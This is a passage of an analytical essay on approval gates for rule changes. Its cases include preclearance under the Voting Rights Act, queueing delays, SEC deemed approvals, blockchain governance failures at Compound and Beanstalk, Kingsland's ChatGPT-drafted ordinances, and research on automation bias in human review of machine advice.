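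If the ratio of six to one had held throughout 1995–2004, the department would have stopped about 940 changes instead of 134, or 0.6 per cent of submissions instead of 0.09. That is seven times the official rate but still a small share of submissions. The Commission had left withdrawals out of its study because it thought they would raise the number of questionable proposals only slightly. But it considered only formal withdrawal letters, while Fraga and Ocampo also counted proposals that officials replaced or abandoned without a letter.

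A withdrawn proposal was not necessarily a bad one. The U.S. *House Report 109-478*, which supported the 2006 extension of the law, counted withdrawals after requests for information as evidence of continued discrimination. But a small town may also drop a harmless change because it would rather keep its old polling place than produce maps and statistics. Researchers would need the original proposal, the department's questions and whatever the town adopted instead to tell these cases apart. If the replacement protects minority voters better, the request for information probably prevented harm. If the town gave up a useful change and adopted nothing, the gate may have caused an unrecorded false rejection.

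Adegbile (2006), a civil-rights lawyer answering questions from the Senate, wanted Congress to look at settled lawsuits as well as withdrawn, altered and abandoned proposals. He warned against a simple comparison between places that needed preclearance and places that did not. The obvious measure is the number of voting-rights lawsuits, but many suits in places that needed preclearance were settled without a published opinion, so a count of published cases could make the two groups look more alike than they were.

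### Whether the department was really looking

The record contains less evidence about rubber-stamping. The department received between 14,000 and 20,000 changes a year in the decade before 2013, or about 56 to 80 per working day. A reviewer could approve a new precinct line in minutes, so the volume alone does not prove neglect. But it left little time for difficult cases unless staff could identify them quickly.

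The department answered every submission in writing, even though silence would have been enough for approval. Those answers show that somebody processed each file, but not that anyone examined it. The requests for information are better evidence of examination, because a reviewer has to notice a problem before asking about it. In the early 1990s, the courts accused the department of objecting too readily. But objections nearly stopped after 1995, and the evidence does not rule out that review became more lenient.

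Later lawsuits could reveal some false approvals. Nobody could challenge a decision to approve in court, but anyone affected could still sue over the new voting rule under other laws. Researchers could count how many approved changes courts later found discriminatory. The count could miss some discriminatory rules, because many people cannot afford to sue, and it could include rules that courts struck down on grounds that Section 5 did not allow the department to consider.

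A better test would have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of approved changes under the same legal standard, without knowing the department's decision. If 1 per cent of the approved changes were harmful, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Across the 1995–2004 submissions, that rate would mean almost 1,500 harmful changes, eleven times the number that the department refused.

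### What happened when the gate disappeared

In 2006 Congress extended Section 5 for another 25 years and kept the old coverage formula. A commentary on FindLaw pointed out that the law had deterred violations so well that Congress would struggle to find enough recent ones to justify keeping it. An approver that had to justify its existence by its refusals would have the same problem, and might have a motive to refuse more.

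On 25 June 2013, in *Shelby County v. Holder*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2013) struck down the formula by five votes to four. The majority accepted that the formula had made sense in 1966, when the covered places shared voting tests and unusually low turnout, but held that Congress could not keep using it decades later. The Court did not rule on Section 5 itself. It left the nationwide ban on racial discrimination in voting intact and said Congress could write a new formula. Courts could still place individual jurisdictions under preclearance after finding constitutional violations.

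In practice, *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) ended nearly all preclearance, because without a formula Section 5 applied to almost no jurisdictions. Ginsburg wrote in dissent that Section 5 was "immobilized". The Congressional Research Service's *The Voting Rights Act* (2023) still described the 2006 amendments as the most recent.

Texas announced within hours of the ruling that it would enforce a photo identification law that the Washington court had refused to approve the year before. North Carolina, where 40 counties had been covered, was considering a fairly narrow identification bill. The day after the ruling, a leading legislator announced a much broader one, and the law that followed also cut early voting and ended same-day registration. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down its main provisions because the legislature had intended to discriminate against Black voters.

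The Texas law shows only that the gate had been blocking something, which was already clear from the list of objections. North Carolina is better evidence of deterrence because the same legislature was working on the same subject before and after the ruling. Its draft became harsher once it no longer needed approval. But this is only one state, and the legislature might have broadened the bill anyway.

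Clarke told the Senate that the decision had given officials a green light to adopt restrictive rules and wait for somebody to sue. She was asking Congress to restore a power that her division had lost. She also described a surge of restrictive laws across the country, but if places that had never needed approval adopted similar laws, the end of preclearance cannot account for all of them. Measuring the deterrent effect would require comparing how much the rules changed in formerly covered places and in similar places that the formula had never covered. Turnout would not be a sufficient measure, because a restrictive law can make voting harder and still provoke a campaign that raises turnout.

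## Deadlines, queues and emergency procedures

While a proposal waits at an approval gate, the old rule stays in force, so a slow approver can block a change without ever refusing it. The wait depends on how many proposals arrive and how fast the approver gets through them. The simplest formula comes from queueing theory:

```
average time in the system = 1 / (review rate − arrival rate)
```

This time covers both the waiting and the review itself. Suppose the fire officer can review 10 proposals a week:

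| Proposals arriving per week | Average time until a decision | Average number awaiting a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 12 | No stable average | Grows by 2 a week |

Increasing the load from 8 proposals a week to 9.5, less than a fifth, quadruples the time from submission to decision because proposals arrive unevenly. An officer with nothing to read on Monday cannot save that time for the six proposals that arrive on Thursday. At 8 a week, the officer is free a fifth of the time and can catch up after a busy spell. At 9.5, the officer is free only a twentieth of the time, so each busy spell tends to run into the next.

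The formula assumes one approver, random and independent arrivals, steady average rates, and review times that vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took the same time, the average wait at 9.5 proposals a week would be about one week instead of two, but it would still climb steeply near 10. If drafters file in batches, the wait is longer than the formula gives. If people stop filing when they see a long queue, the backlog stops growing only because some proposals are never filed.

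Review capacity matters more when rules can be drafted quickly. A group that needs a day to write each rule can't file many, but a language model can produce dozens of drafts in an afternoon, and the officer still has to read them one at a time. If filings rise from 8 a week to 12 and the officer reviews 10, about 104 proposals will be waiting after a year, which is more than ten weeks' work. Raising capacity to 13 reviews a week would bring the average time from filing to decision down to one week. Reviewing urgent proposals first mostly makes the others wait longer. The officer could also keep up by reading less carefully, but this would look like an improvement in the formula because it doesn't measure the quality of review.

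### What silence means

A deadline determines what happens to proposals the approver fails to reach, but it doesn't increase the approver's capacity to review them. These proposals pass under deemed approval, fail under deemed rejection, and stay in the queue under automatic extension, while the old rule continues.

If 12 proposals are filed each week and the officer can review 10, deemed approval passes at least two a week unread, deemed rejection rejects at least two, and automatic extension adds two to the backlog. The default matters even when the officer can keep up on average. In the same queueing model, with a two-week deadline, about 2 per cent of proposals would miss the deadline at 8 filings a week and about 37 per cent at 9.5. The real figures would be somewhat lower, because a proposal that passes or fails by default leaves the queue, which shortens the wait for the rest.

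If the approver hasn't read a proposal, only the collective has reviewed it. In the earlier example with 1,000 proposals, 630 good ones and 60 bad ones reached the approver. If nobody can read them, adopting them all is better than rejecting them all unless a bad rule does more than 10.5 times (630/60) as much harm as a good rule does good. Deemed approval therefore makes sense for a competent group whose mistakes do little harm, but it is a poor default where mistakes can be dangerous, as with rules about fire exits.

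Proposers and approvers may also exploit the default. Under deemed approval, a group can file a doubtful rule with fifty harmless ones and hope the deadline passes before anyone reviews it. Under deemed rejection, an approver can block a proposal by letting the deadline pass, without giving a reason that anyone could dispute. Automatic extension also blocks the proposal for as long as it lasts, and nobody has to take responsibility for the delay.

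### Rule changes at American stock exchanges

American stock exchanges, clearing agencies and other self-regulatory organisations write many of their own rules. Under Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, they must file every change with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes the proposal and invites comments.

*Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, in the U.S. Code, gives the SEC 45 days from the publication of a proposed rule change to approve it, disapprove it, or open proceedings on whether to disapprove it. The SEC can take up to 45 more days if it publishes its reasons or the exchange agrees. Once it opens proceedings, it has 180 days from publication to decide, and it can extend this to 240 on the same conditions. If it misses either deadline, the change counts as approved. Congress set these limits in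 2010. Before that, the SEC had 35 days for the first step and could extend this to 90, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile.

An approver that controls publication could delay the start of its own deadline by not publishing. To prevent this, Congress provided that if an exchange posts its proposal on a public website and the SEC fails to send the notice to the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, within 15 days, the deadline is counted from the day of the posting.

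The SEC must approve a change if it finds the change consistent with the securities laws, and must disapprove it if it does not make that finding. Approval by default fits awkwardly with this test, because a change that has not convinced the commissioners fails if they decide the case but passes if they never do.

Some changes take effect as soon as the exchange files them. The exchange must designate the change as an interpretation of an existing rule, a fee, or a matter of its own administration, though the SEC can add other categories. The SEC can suspend such a change within 60 days of the filing, and must then open proceedings on it. The change remains valid for the time it was in force before the suspension, so an exchange can charge a new fee for up to two months before the SEC stops it.

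In the SEC's procedure, the exchange proposing a rule change chooses its class. Exchanges filed monthly charges for connecting to other markets' data feeds as immediately effective, and the SEC suspended them (Federal Register, May 2021). The charges included $3,000 for one feed and $3,500 for another. The same thing happened with the price of a data feed called cToM (Federal Register, September 2021). The exchanges had correctly classified these changes as fees, but a category that seems routine can still contain changes that the approver wants to examine.

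How soon a rule change takes effect can also depend more on its category than on its novelty. In August 2025, the SEC listed a new market data report from the exchange Cboe BZX as immediately effective. On the same list, it gave itself more time to consider whether that exchange could list a fund based on the cryptocurrency Solana.

A proposer can also save time by copying a rule change already approved for a competitor. BOX, an options exchange, wanted to remove a 25,000-contract cap on options on certain Bitcoin funds after the SEC had approved similar changes elsewhere. Charltons Quantum reports that the SEC saw no new legal issue and waived the usual 30-day wait. This spares the approver from deciding the same question repeatedly, but if the first approval was a mistake, copies of the rule take effect faster than the original did.

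Under SEC Rule 19b-4(e), which Chan Robles reproduces, an exchange can list a new derivative product without a rule filing if the SEC has already approved the exchange's trading rules and procedures for that class of product. This shortens the queue because fewer filings arrive. The approver has to examine the class carefully, though, since it will not examine every product in it.

A group that adopts a fast class could reduce the incentive to misuse it by having the approver or a fixed test assign the class. In the building, for example, a rule could qualify for the fast class only if a dry run shows that it never allows more agents into a room. The group could also require proposers to give back whatever they gained from a fast change that later fails.

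### When the approver cannot act

The SEC still counted days of the autumn 2025 government shutdown as business days under rules that count days, according to guidance summarised by Ropes & Gray (2025). The deadlines for exchange rules also kept running. A Federal Register (2025) notice lists sixteen rule changes by fourteen exchanges that passed by default between 20 October and 15 November.

Five of them added hardware services to exchanges' fee schedules and passed after 45 days without a first decision from the SEC. The SEC had opened proceedings on the other eleven, ten of which dealt with options on commodity-based funds. Ten of the eleven passed 240 days after publication, the last possible day. The SEC could still have extended the deadline for the eleventh and for the five hardware changes by publishing a reason. It can extend the deadlines for many proposals in one notice. The SEC's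 *Notice of Designation of a Longer Period for Commission Action* covers pending changes from fifteen organisations.

The notice of the sixteen approvals gives no reason for the SEC's inaction. The shutdown is the obvious reason for most of it, but seven changes passed on 14 and 15 November, after the SEC had issued its post-shutdown guidance, which Freshfields' *Issuer Action Guide* dates to 13 November. The commissioners may have had no time to catch up or may have been content to let these changes pass, and deemed approval does not show which.

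FERC, which approves the electricity standards, had a similar problem in 2017. It normally has five commissioners and needs three to transact business. A resignation on 3 February left it with two, and it did not have three again until 10 August.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Loss of Quorum at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2017) shows that the lack of a quorum let some proposals take effect without a decision but delayed others. Some filings that changed energy rates could take effect automatically by law, with no refunds for customers if the rates proved too high and no right of appeal for opponents. Pipeline certificates, some mergers and new regulations had to wait. Almost 60 major pipeline projects were pending at the time.

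The commissioners had prepared for this on their last day with a quorum by delegating some of their powers to staff. Staff could, for example, suspend a rate filing or let it take effect subject to refund and a later order from the commissioners. The refund condition is a useful addition to the three defaults because it lets a change go ahead while keeping its financial effects reversible. When an exchange's fee is suspended, there is no such protection for the months already charged.

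FERC's *Staff Activities During the No-Quorum Period* (2017) reports 200 orders under the new authority, of which 68 were subject to further order by the commissioners. The delegation could last no longer than 14 days after a quorum returned, according to FERC's *Commission Delegates Authority to Staff in Absence of Quorum* (2017).

JD Supra's *The Validity of Substantive Delegation Orders by FERC Staff* saw little legal risk in delegating procedural work, such as scheduling conferences, but questioned whether staff could issue substantive orders when the commission itself could not act. The delegation was also possible only because the commissioners knew they were about to lose their quorum, since the two who remained could not have voted for it a day later.

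### A repair that had to wait at Compound

Some groups deliberately delay every change with a timelock, a fixed period between adopting a change and executing it. This gives people a chance to object, prepare or leave. Timelocks are common in blockchain services, where programs carry out adopted changes automatically and money sent to the wrong place is hard to recover.

Compound is a lending service of this kind. Holders of its token, COMP, vote on changes to its programs. In 2021 every change took seven days, which BeInCrypto breaks down into two days of review, three days of voting and a two-day timelock.

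On 29 September 2021, Compound executed Proposal 62, which had passed by 729,781 votes to none and set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers. According to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021), the new code had a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than intended.

A community member submitted a repair within hours, but it had to go through the same seven-day process as any other change. According to Tally Newsletter's *Issue 47*, observers at first thought that at most 280,000 COMP were at risk, the amount in the program that paid the rewards. In the meantime, however, that program kept receiving more COMP from a reserve, and the amount at risk rose to about 480,000.

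The first repair, Proposal 63, would have temporarily switched off the rewards and broken other companies' services that claimed them automatically for users. It still won its vote, by 1,045,810 to 162,221, but its author cancelled it on 6 October. Proposal 64 fixed the bug without breaking those services and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty change. By mid-October, users had returned about 163,000 COMP, and roughly 200,000 were still missing. Tally had valued a slightly smaller loss at about $60 million.

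The delay gave people time to discover the side effects of Proposal 63, which would otherwise have taken effect within hours, so the case does not simply show that the delay should have been shorter. But the delay had not helped anyone find the bug in Proposal 62, although several community members had checked the code. A timelock allows time for review, but it does not ensure that anyone reviews the change or help them understand it.

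Compound's main problem was that it treated all changes alike. Delaying the new reward rates by another month would probably have done little harm, but each day without a repair did a great deal. Tally's newsletter discusses two remedies: a small committee that can bypass the normal process, and a special class of proposals with a shorter delay and a higher voting threshold.

### The fast vote at Beanstalk

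Beanstalk, a blockchain service that issued a digital currency, had a fast voting procedure. According to *Governance Hacking*, a proposal could take effect 24 hours after submission if it had more than two thirds of the votes.

On 17 April 2022, an attacker used this route to take about $77 million of users' assets. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the developers' own statement, explains that the attacker used a flash loan, a loan taken out and repaid within a single transaction. The loan gave the attacker enough votes to pass a harmful proposal immediately. The developers acknowledged that the vote count had no protection against borrowed votes, according to the project's summary as quoted by The Paypers.

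If someone can borrow votes for a few seconds, passing a two-thirds threshold is weak evidence that an urgent change has broad support. Raising the threshold, even to nine tenths, would mainly increase the amount an attacker has to borrow. Halborn, a security company, notes that the one-day delay could have given people a chance to stop the proposal, but apparently nobody noticed it. As at Compound, people had time to examine the change but did not find the problem.

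Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the auditor, Omniscia, said the live code differed from the code it had audited. The developers rejected this account. Whoever is right, an approver needs a way to confirm that the text or program that takes effect is the one it approved.

Once alerted, Beanstalk's developers shut off voting and paused the whole service. These emergency controls worked, but the money was already gone.

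### Delays that grow with objection

Some newer designs, such as Lido's, vary the length of the delay. Lido pools people's ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and stakes it, which means locking it up to help secure the network in return for rewards. Depositors receive a token called stETH. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on the rules that govern the depositors' money.

In June 2025, LDO holders voted to let depositors slow down the holders' own decisions, according to The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* (2025). Support was almost unanimous, though turnout only just met the quorum.

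According to Lido's *Dual Governance 101*, a change that LDO holders have adopted normally waits four days before taking effect (three, in Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance*). Depositors who object can lock up their tokens during this time. Locking 1 per cent of all depositors' tokens adds five days to the wait, and the delay grows with the amount locked, up to 45 extra days at 10 per cent. If the 10 per cent remains locked until the delay ends, no change can take effect until the objectors have withdrawn their money.

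Lido chose a variable delay for rule changes because the time depositors need to withdraw also varies. When many want to withdraw at once, Ethereum can take weeks or months to release their deposits. A fixed delay long enough to cover those periods would hold up every routine change, and a shorter one would sometimes let a rule take effect before depositors who objected to it could withdraw.

The design also limits a minority's power to block proposals. Runtime Verification, a company that reviewed the design, proved that the delay has a maximum length unless the objectors trigger the mass exit. In a long deadlock, a committee of outsiders can force a stuck proposal through if two of the committee's three parts agree.

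Objecting takes a lot of money, however. Runtime Verification put Lido's holdings at $33 billion, so the first delay requires about $330 million in locked tokens. Large depositors may manage this alone, but small ones must find each other within a few days. A delay triggered by objections also offers no protection against a fault nobody has noticed. A proposal like Compound's number 62, which had no votes against it, would pass after the normal wait.

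### What an emergency route needs

A group can set limits on an emergency route by estimating how much damage its misuse could do. A narrow scope limits the harm a bad measure can do each day, and an expiry date limits how long the measure lasts. Later review can end a bad measure before it expires, and people have less reason to invent an emergency if they know their decision will be examined.

| Emergency power | What it permits | When it ends | What happens afterwards |
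|---|---|---|---|
| SEC's summary procedure | A rule change that appears necessary to protect investors, markets or funds | No fixed date | The exchange must file promptly, and the SEC can suspend the change within 60 days of that filing |
| FERC's delegation to staff in 2017 | Certain rate filings, time extensions, and uncontested waivers and settlements | At most 14 days after a quorum returned | 68 of the 200 orders were subject to further order |
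| Lido's withdrawal pause | Pausing either or both of two named programs | After 11 days, with one use only | Withdrawals resume unless another committee extends the pause |
| Beanstalk's fast vote | Any proposal with a two-thirds majority | Never | No review |

Scope matters most of the three when harm is quick and permanent. An expiry date would not have helped Beanstalk's users, because the proposal did all its damage when it took effect. If the fast vote had allowed voters only to pause the service, an attacker with a borrowed majority could have interrupted it but not emptied the accounts.

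In the building, the fire officer might have emergency power to suspend any exception to the capacity limit for one week. The worst result of a wrong decision would be a week of cancelled meetings. The agents should not have emergency power to raise the limit, because a single overcrowded evening could kill someone. An emergency route is safest when it can only pause a rule or restore an earlier approved version, while the permanent replacement goes through the ordinary approval gate.

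Pauses can still hurt people. Proposal 63 would have interrupted services unrelated to the bug, and users cannot withdraw their money during Lido's 11-day pause, even if they need it. A pause therefore needs its own end date. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* sets tight limits on the power to pause. Three of six committee members can use it, and it lapses if they haven't done so by 1 March 2026.

Someone also has to decide what counts as an emergency. Under the SEC's summary procedure, the SEC decides, not the exchange that wants the change, whereas at Beanstalk any proposal with enough votes qualified. An emergency proposal should go directly to the people who could stop it, because a day's delay adds no scrutiny if nobody notices the proposal.

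Expiry dates are not fully reliable, because groups can extend them. Lido's dual governance began with another safeguard, a committee that could switch off the whole mechanism if someone found a serious flaw in it. This power was due to end on 20 June 2026. That year, *Extend Dual Governance Emergency Protection for one additional year* proposed keeping it until June 2027. The stated reason was that AI tools were finding flaws in audited programs at an increasing rate, including weaknesses in Lido's own code that nobody had exploited. This is a sensible reason, but it may well apply just as much when the extension ends.

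The LDO holders also had a conflict of interest in the renewal vote. They were deciding whether to keep a power to switch off the mechanism, which would remove the depositors' check and return full control to the LDO holders. But the extension had to pass through dual governance, so depositors who distrusted it could delay it by locking up their tokens.

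## Human approvers facing machine-drafted rules

In October 2025 the city council of Kingsland, Georgia, had about two weeks to consider a water ordinance that the city manager, Lee Spell, had drafted with ChatGPT in three minutes. Spell has run the city of about 20,000 people since 2014. He wrote the drafts, and the council voted on whether to approve them.

The details became public through Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). The journalist Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions that officials had used to write laws. Some governments refused, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots. Spell handed over the history of his free ChatGPT account, which held 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Kingsland stands out because its manager was unusually open,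 and it may be better or worse than other cities at reviewing such drafts.

### Three minutes for a water ordinance

The ordinance dealt with backflow, which happens when used or polluted water runs back into the drinking-water pipes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, Spell requested the text with a one-sentence prompt. ChatGPT wrote a draft and offered a fully formatted version, and Spell replied "yes" 40 seconds later. He also said yes when it offered a resolution setting fees and then a guide to putting the rules into practice. The council approved the package almost word for word.

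The city's water superintendent, Brian Gaddy, told Hsieh that he had read the ordinance before it went to the council. But he did not recognise a $50 inspection fee, and he said the $25 annual fee for registering each device was a mistake, because owners were supposed to pay it once. Over ten years, an owner would pay $250 per device instead of $25.

Gaddy knew the right answer as soon as somebody asked him about that specific fee. He had not spotted the error by reading the ordinance, though he may never have seen the figures if they were only in the separate fee resolution. Either way, the city had an expert who could have caught the error in a minute, but its procedure did not include asking him about the fee.

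It is unclear who chose some other figures in Kingsland's rules. One ordinance requires tiny houses to stand at least 500 feet from existing single-family subdivisions. According to a column in the Uruguayan newspaper El País, Spell could not remember whether he or ChatGPT had chosen the distance. When Hsieh asked for the reasons for a decision in a resolution that halted apartment building, Spell said he would have to ask GPT.

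In November 2025, ChatGPT drafted a policy on Title VI, a federal law against discrimination, from a single prompt, and the council adopted it 4–0 four days later. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) reports that only the contact details had changed. A standard text may well be adequate here, since many cities need such a policy and much of its content follows from federal law. But somebody has to choose the amount of a fee or a minimum distance.

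### A zoning district from another county

The data centre ordinance began on 23 December 2025. Spell had heard talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland, which had no standards for one. He found rules that DeKalb County, near Atlanta, was considering, pasted them into ChatGPT and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. Before the council voted on 9 March 2026, one member praised the work and mentioned not knowing who had put it together. The ordinance passed 3–0, with one member absent.

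The ordinance allowed data centres of 100,000 square feet or more only in light and heavy industrial districts, and only with a special permit. Kingsland has no heavy industrial district. The City of Kingsland's *Establishment of Districts* lists a "Wholesale and Light Industrial District" and a "General Industrial District". DeKalb has a heavy industrial district, which appears in the January 2026 version of its draft (DeKalb County, 2026). Spell had used an earlier version, but the district's name probably came from DeKalb's draft.

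The ordinance also required cooling systems that recirculate their water, and let the city manager approve an alternative if an engineer certified that it saved as much water. In Kingsland, the planning commission or the council usually makes such decisions, so Spell had submitted a rule that gave his own office a new power. This may have been a drafting accident, but an approver should examine any clause that gives the proposer more power, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

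DeKalb's own process was much slower. Its planners worked with the county's water department, the power company and data centre developers. Five community councils then gave advice in October 2025. One recommended approval and four wanted a delay, one of them because it had no final draft to read. The planning commission, which had postponed its decision in September, recommended approval in November. By June 2026 a new version had increased the buffer around homes from 500 to 750 feet. The county commission then unanimously rejected the whole proposal after about a year of work, as WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026) reports.

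Within eleven weeks, Kingsland thus adopted a version of rules that DeKalb County had written, was still revising, and later rejected. Kingsland copied the text without the knowledge that DeKalb's planners and residents had contributed. DeKalb's staff, for example, supported keeping data centres away from homes partly because the county relies on a single water source and they wanted to prevent heavy users from clustering. Kingsland's ordinance also had a 500-foot buffer around residential land, but whether that distance suits Kingsland depends on its own water system.

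DeKalb could take its time because it had stopped accepting applications for data centres in July 2025. Kingsland had no such pause, and eleven days after the vote a businessman, Kirk Tovey, applied to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres.

### The missing hearing

In April, Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, an environmental group, told Spell that the council had passed the ordinance without a public hearing. Georgia's zoning law, as quoted in *Hoechstetter v. Pickens County*, requires a hearing before any "zoning decision", with notice published 15 to 45 days ahead. Adopting a zoning ordinance or changing its text counts as such a decision.

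The ordinance set which districts could have data centres and how far they had to be from homes, as zoning rules do. Spell told Hsieh that the law might still not have required a hearing, because the ordinance did not explicitly amend the zoning code. But if leaving out the word "amend" were enough to avoid a hearing, any zoning change could be made without one.

While preparing an email to Floore after their meeting, Spell asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound[ing] like we broke the law", according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). On 4 May, the city published a notice in which he apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight". ChatGPT had drafted the apology too, and Spell had asked it whether the text looked AI-created. News4Jax's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) reports that city staff also had doubts about how the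 ordinance fitted the zoning regulations.

Tovey withdrew his application the same day. The commander of a nearby naval submarine base had asked the city to put it on hold, and The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026) also mentions concern about the environment. The city first proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. On 11 May the council instead rescinded it 4–0, refusing data centre applications for 365 days.

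When Hsieh showed Spell that whole ordinances had come from ChatGPT, he replied that "every single ordinance does get human review". This is probably true in the sense that at least one person looked at each text. It does not tell us what that person compared the text with, or whether he or she had the knowledge to find a mistake. The faults in Kingsland called for different checks:

| Fault | Kind | A check that could have caught it |
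|---|---|---|
| A district that the city does not have | Drafting | Compare every district named with the city's own list |
| An annual fee that should have been paid once | Drafting | Ask the water superintendent to confirm each fee |
| A new power for the city manager | Drafting | List every clause that changes who decides |
| No public hearing | Procedural | Require proof of the hearing before the vote |

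ChatGPT did not cause the procedural fault. Even a perfect draft would have needed a hearing, and the council could have skipped it for a lawyer's draft too. Drafting faults also occur without AI. Cities copied each other's ordinances long before chatbots, and a hurried official could have left in DeKalb's district while doing so. Without a count of mistakes in Kingsland's older ordinances, nobody can say whether ChatGPT made them more common.

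An official who has to write a fee schedule must come up with a number, perhaps by calling the water department, but one who only has to accept an offer can more easily skip that useful step. The Georgia Municipal Association's *City Clerk Handbook* calls review by the city attorney the most effective way to get a well-drafted ordinance. Spell often took on work that a larger city would give to an in-house lawyer, so in Kingsland the drafter may also have been the closest thing to a specialist reviewer.

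### Federal rules drafted with Gemini

Spell started using ChatGPT informally, whereas the U.S. Department of Transportation, whose rules cover aircraft, cars and pipelines, made AI drafting official policy. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department planned to write regulations with Gemini, Google's language model. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule. He wanted the department to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Federal rules often take months or years to reach that point.

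The officials argued that much of a rulemaking document is routine explanation, which a model can write and staff can check. Delay can also do harm, since an outdated safety rule stays in force while its replacement is drafted. Zerzan said the department needed rules that were "good enough", not perfect. Critics inside and outside the department replied that language models make things up and that mistakes in transport rules can kill people. By the time of the report, the department had used Gemini for an aviation rule it had not yet published.

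The 20 minutes cover only drafting the rule. Staff still have to find out how often a part fails, what an inspection costs and whether a new requirement contradicts an old one. A quick draft saves them some writing time if they do this work first. If they start with the draft, they have to find evidence for claims it already makes, and may be tempted to look only for evidence that fits.

White House review is an approval gate. Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, agencies must send their significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), normally once before publishing a proposal for public comment and again before issuing the final rule. OIRA, which has only a few dozen staff, circulates the draft to other agencies and checks the analysis of costs and benefits. It usually has up to 90 days, which can be extended. It can clear the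 rule, negotiate changes, or remand the rule to the agency with a written explanation.

If agencies draft faster and OIRA's staff does not grow, OIRA's delays will lengthen as the queue formula given earlier describes. OIRA also reviews rules with the president's priorities and the whole economy in mind. Its economists may question a cost estimate but be unable to tell that a required pressure is wrong for a particular type of pipeline, so the department's own engineers would have to notice that error.

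### What a court can learn about a draft

People harmed by a federal rule can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. The court looks at whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice. In most cases it relies on the administrative record, the material the agency based its decision on. Agencies usually leave internal drafts out of this record, and challengers rarely get permission to question officials about how they reached a decision.

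Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that undisclosed AI drafting leaves litigants without the facts they need to challenge a rule. Suppose an agency requires an inspection every six months and explains in the published rule that it also considered intervals of three and twelve months. If a model wrote that explanation and no official considered the alternatives, the explanation is false. But a challenger who doesn't know a model was used has no reason to ask, and a court will normally presume that the officials did their job.

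Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to show the public what changed between the draft sent to OIRA and the published rule. It does not cover the earlier changes between the model's output and the OIRA draft, which would reveal how much staff contributed.

One objection is that courts judge the reasons an agency gives, regardless of who or what drafted them. Junior staff and contractors have always drafted rules for officials to sign, and an explanation that fits the evidence is no worse for having come from a model. The objection is strong where the record lets a court check the reasoning, as with a calculation of costs. It is weaker where the law requires an official to exercise judgement, because then it matters whether anyone did. When a contractor writes the draft, the official can at least ask the contractor why it says six months.

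### How people review machine advice

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The best experiments on it come mainly from medicine, where researchers can deliberately give doctors wrong advice.

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians, all trained in using AI, to diagnose six written cases. One group could consult correct ChatGPT recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent on average and the second 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 7 to 21. The bad advice evidently lowered scores despite the physicians' training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the effect.

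Experience seems to offer more protection. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
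| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time, though some of those X-rays may have been hard to classify without any suggestion. With correct suggestions, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a test that used only good advice would have missed the difference between them. Similarly, a council acting as an approval gate could approve a hundred sound ordinances without showing what it would do with an unsound one.

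Adding a person does not always improve on the machine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This suggests giving each reviewer the part of a rule they know best. Gaddy should have reviewed the water fees, and somebody who knew the zoning map should have reviewed the districts.

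These experiments differ from rule approval in several ways. Participants usually had to give their own answer, while a council member can simply vote yes. Most worked alone, while a council can discuss a draft, and a doubtful member can alert the others. Doctors also see many similar cases and learn the results of some, but a council may never find out that a fee was wrong. I expect this last difference to make councils worse at vetting rules, but the experiments do not test it.

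### Ben Green's objection to oversight requirements

Laws and guidelines often require a person to oversee government algorithms in order to address their risks. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found two faults. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies make it easier to adopt flawed systems, because human oversight reassures the public. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

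Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would get to review this justification before the agency could go ahead. By this standard, the city would have to test Spell's assurance of human review.

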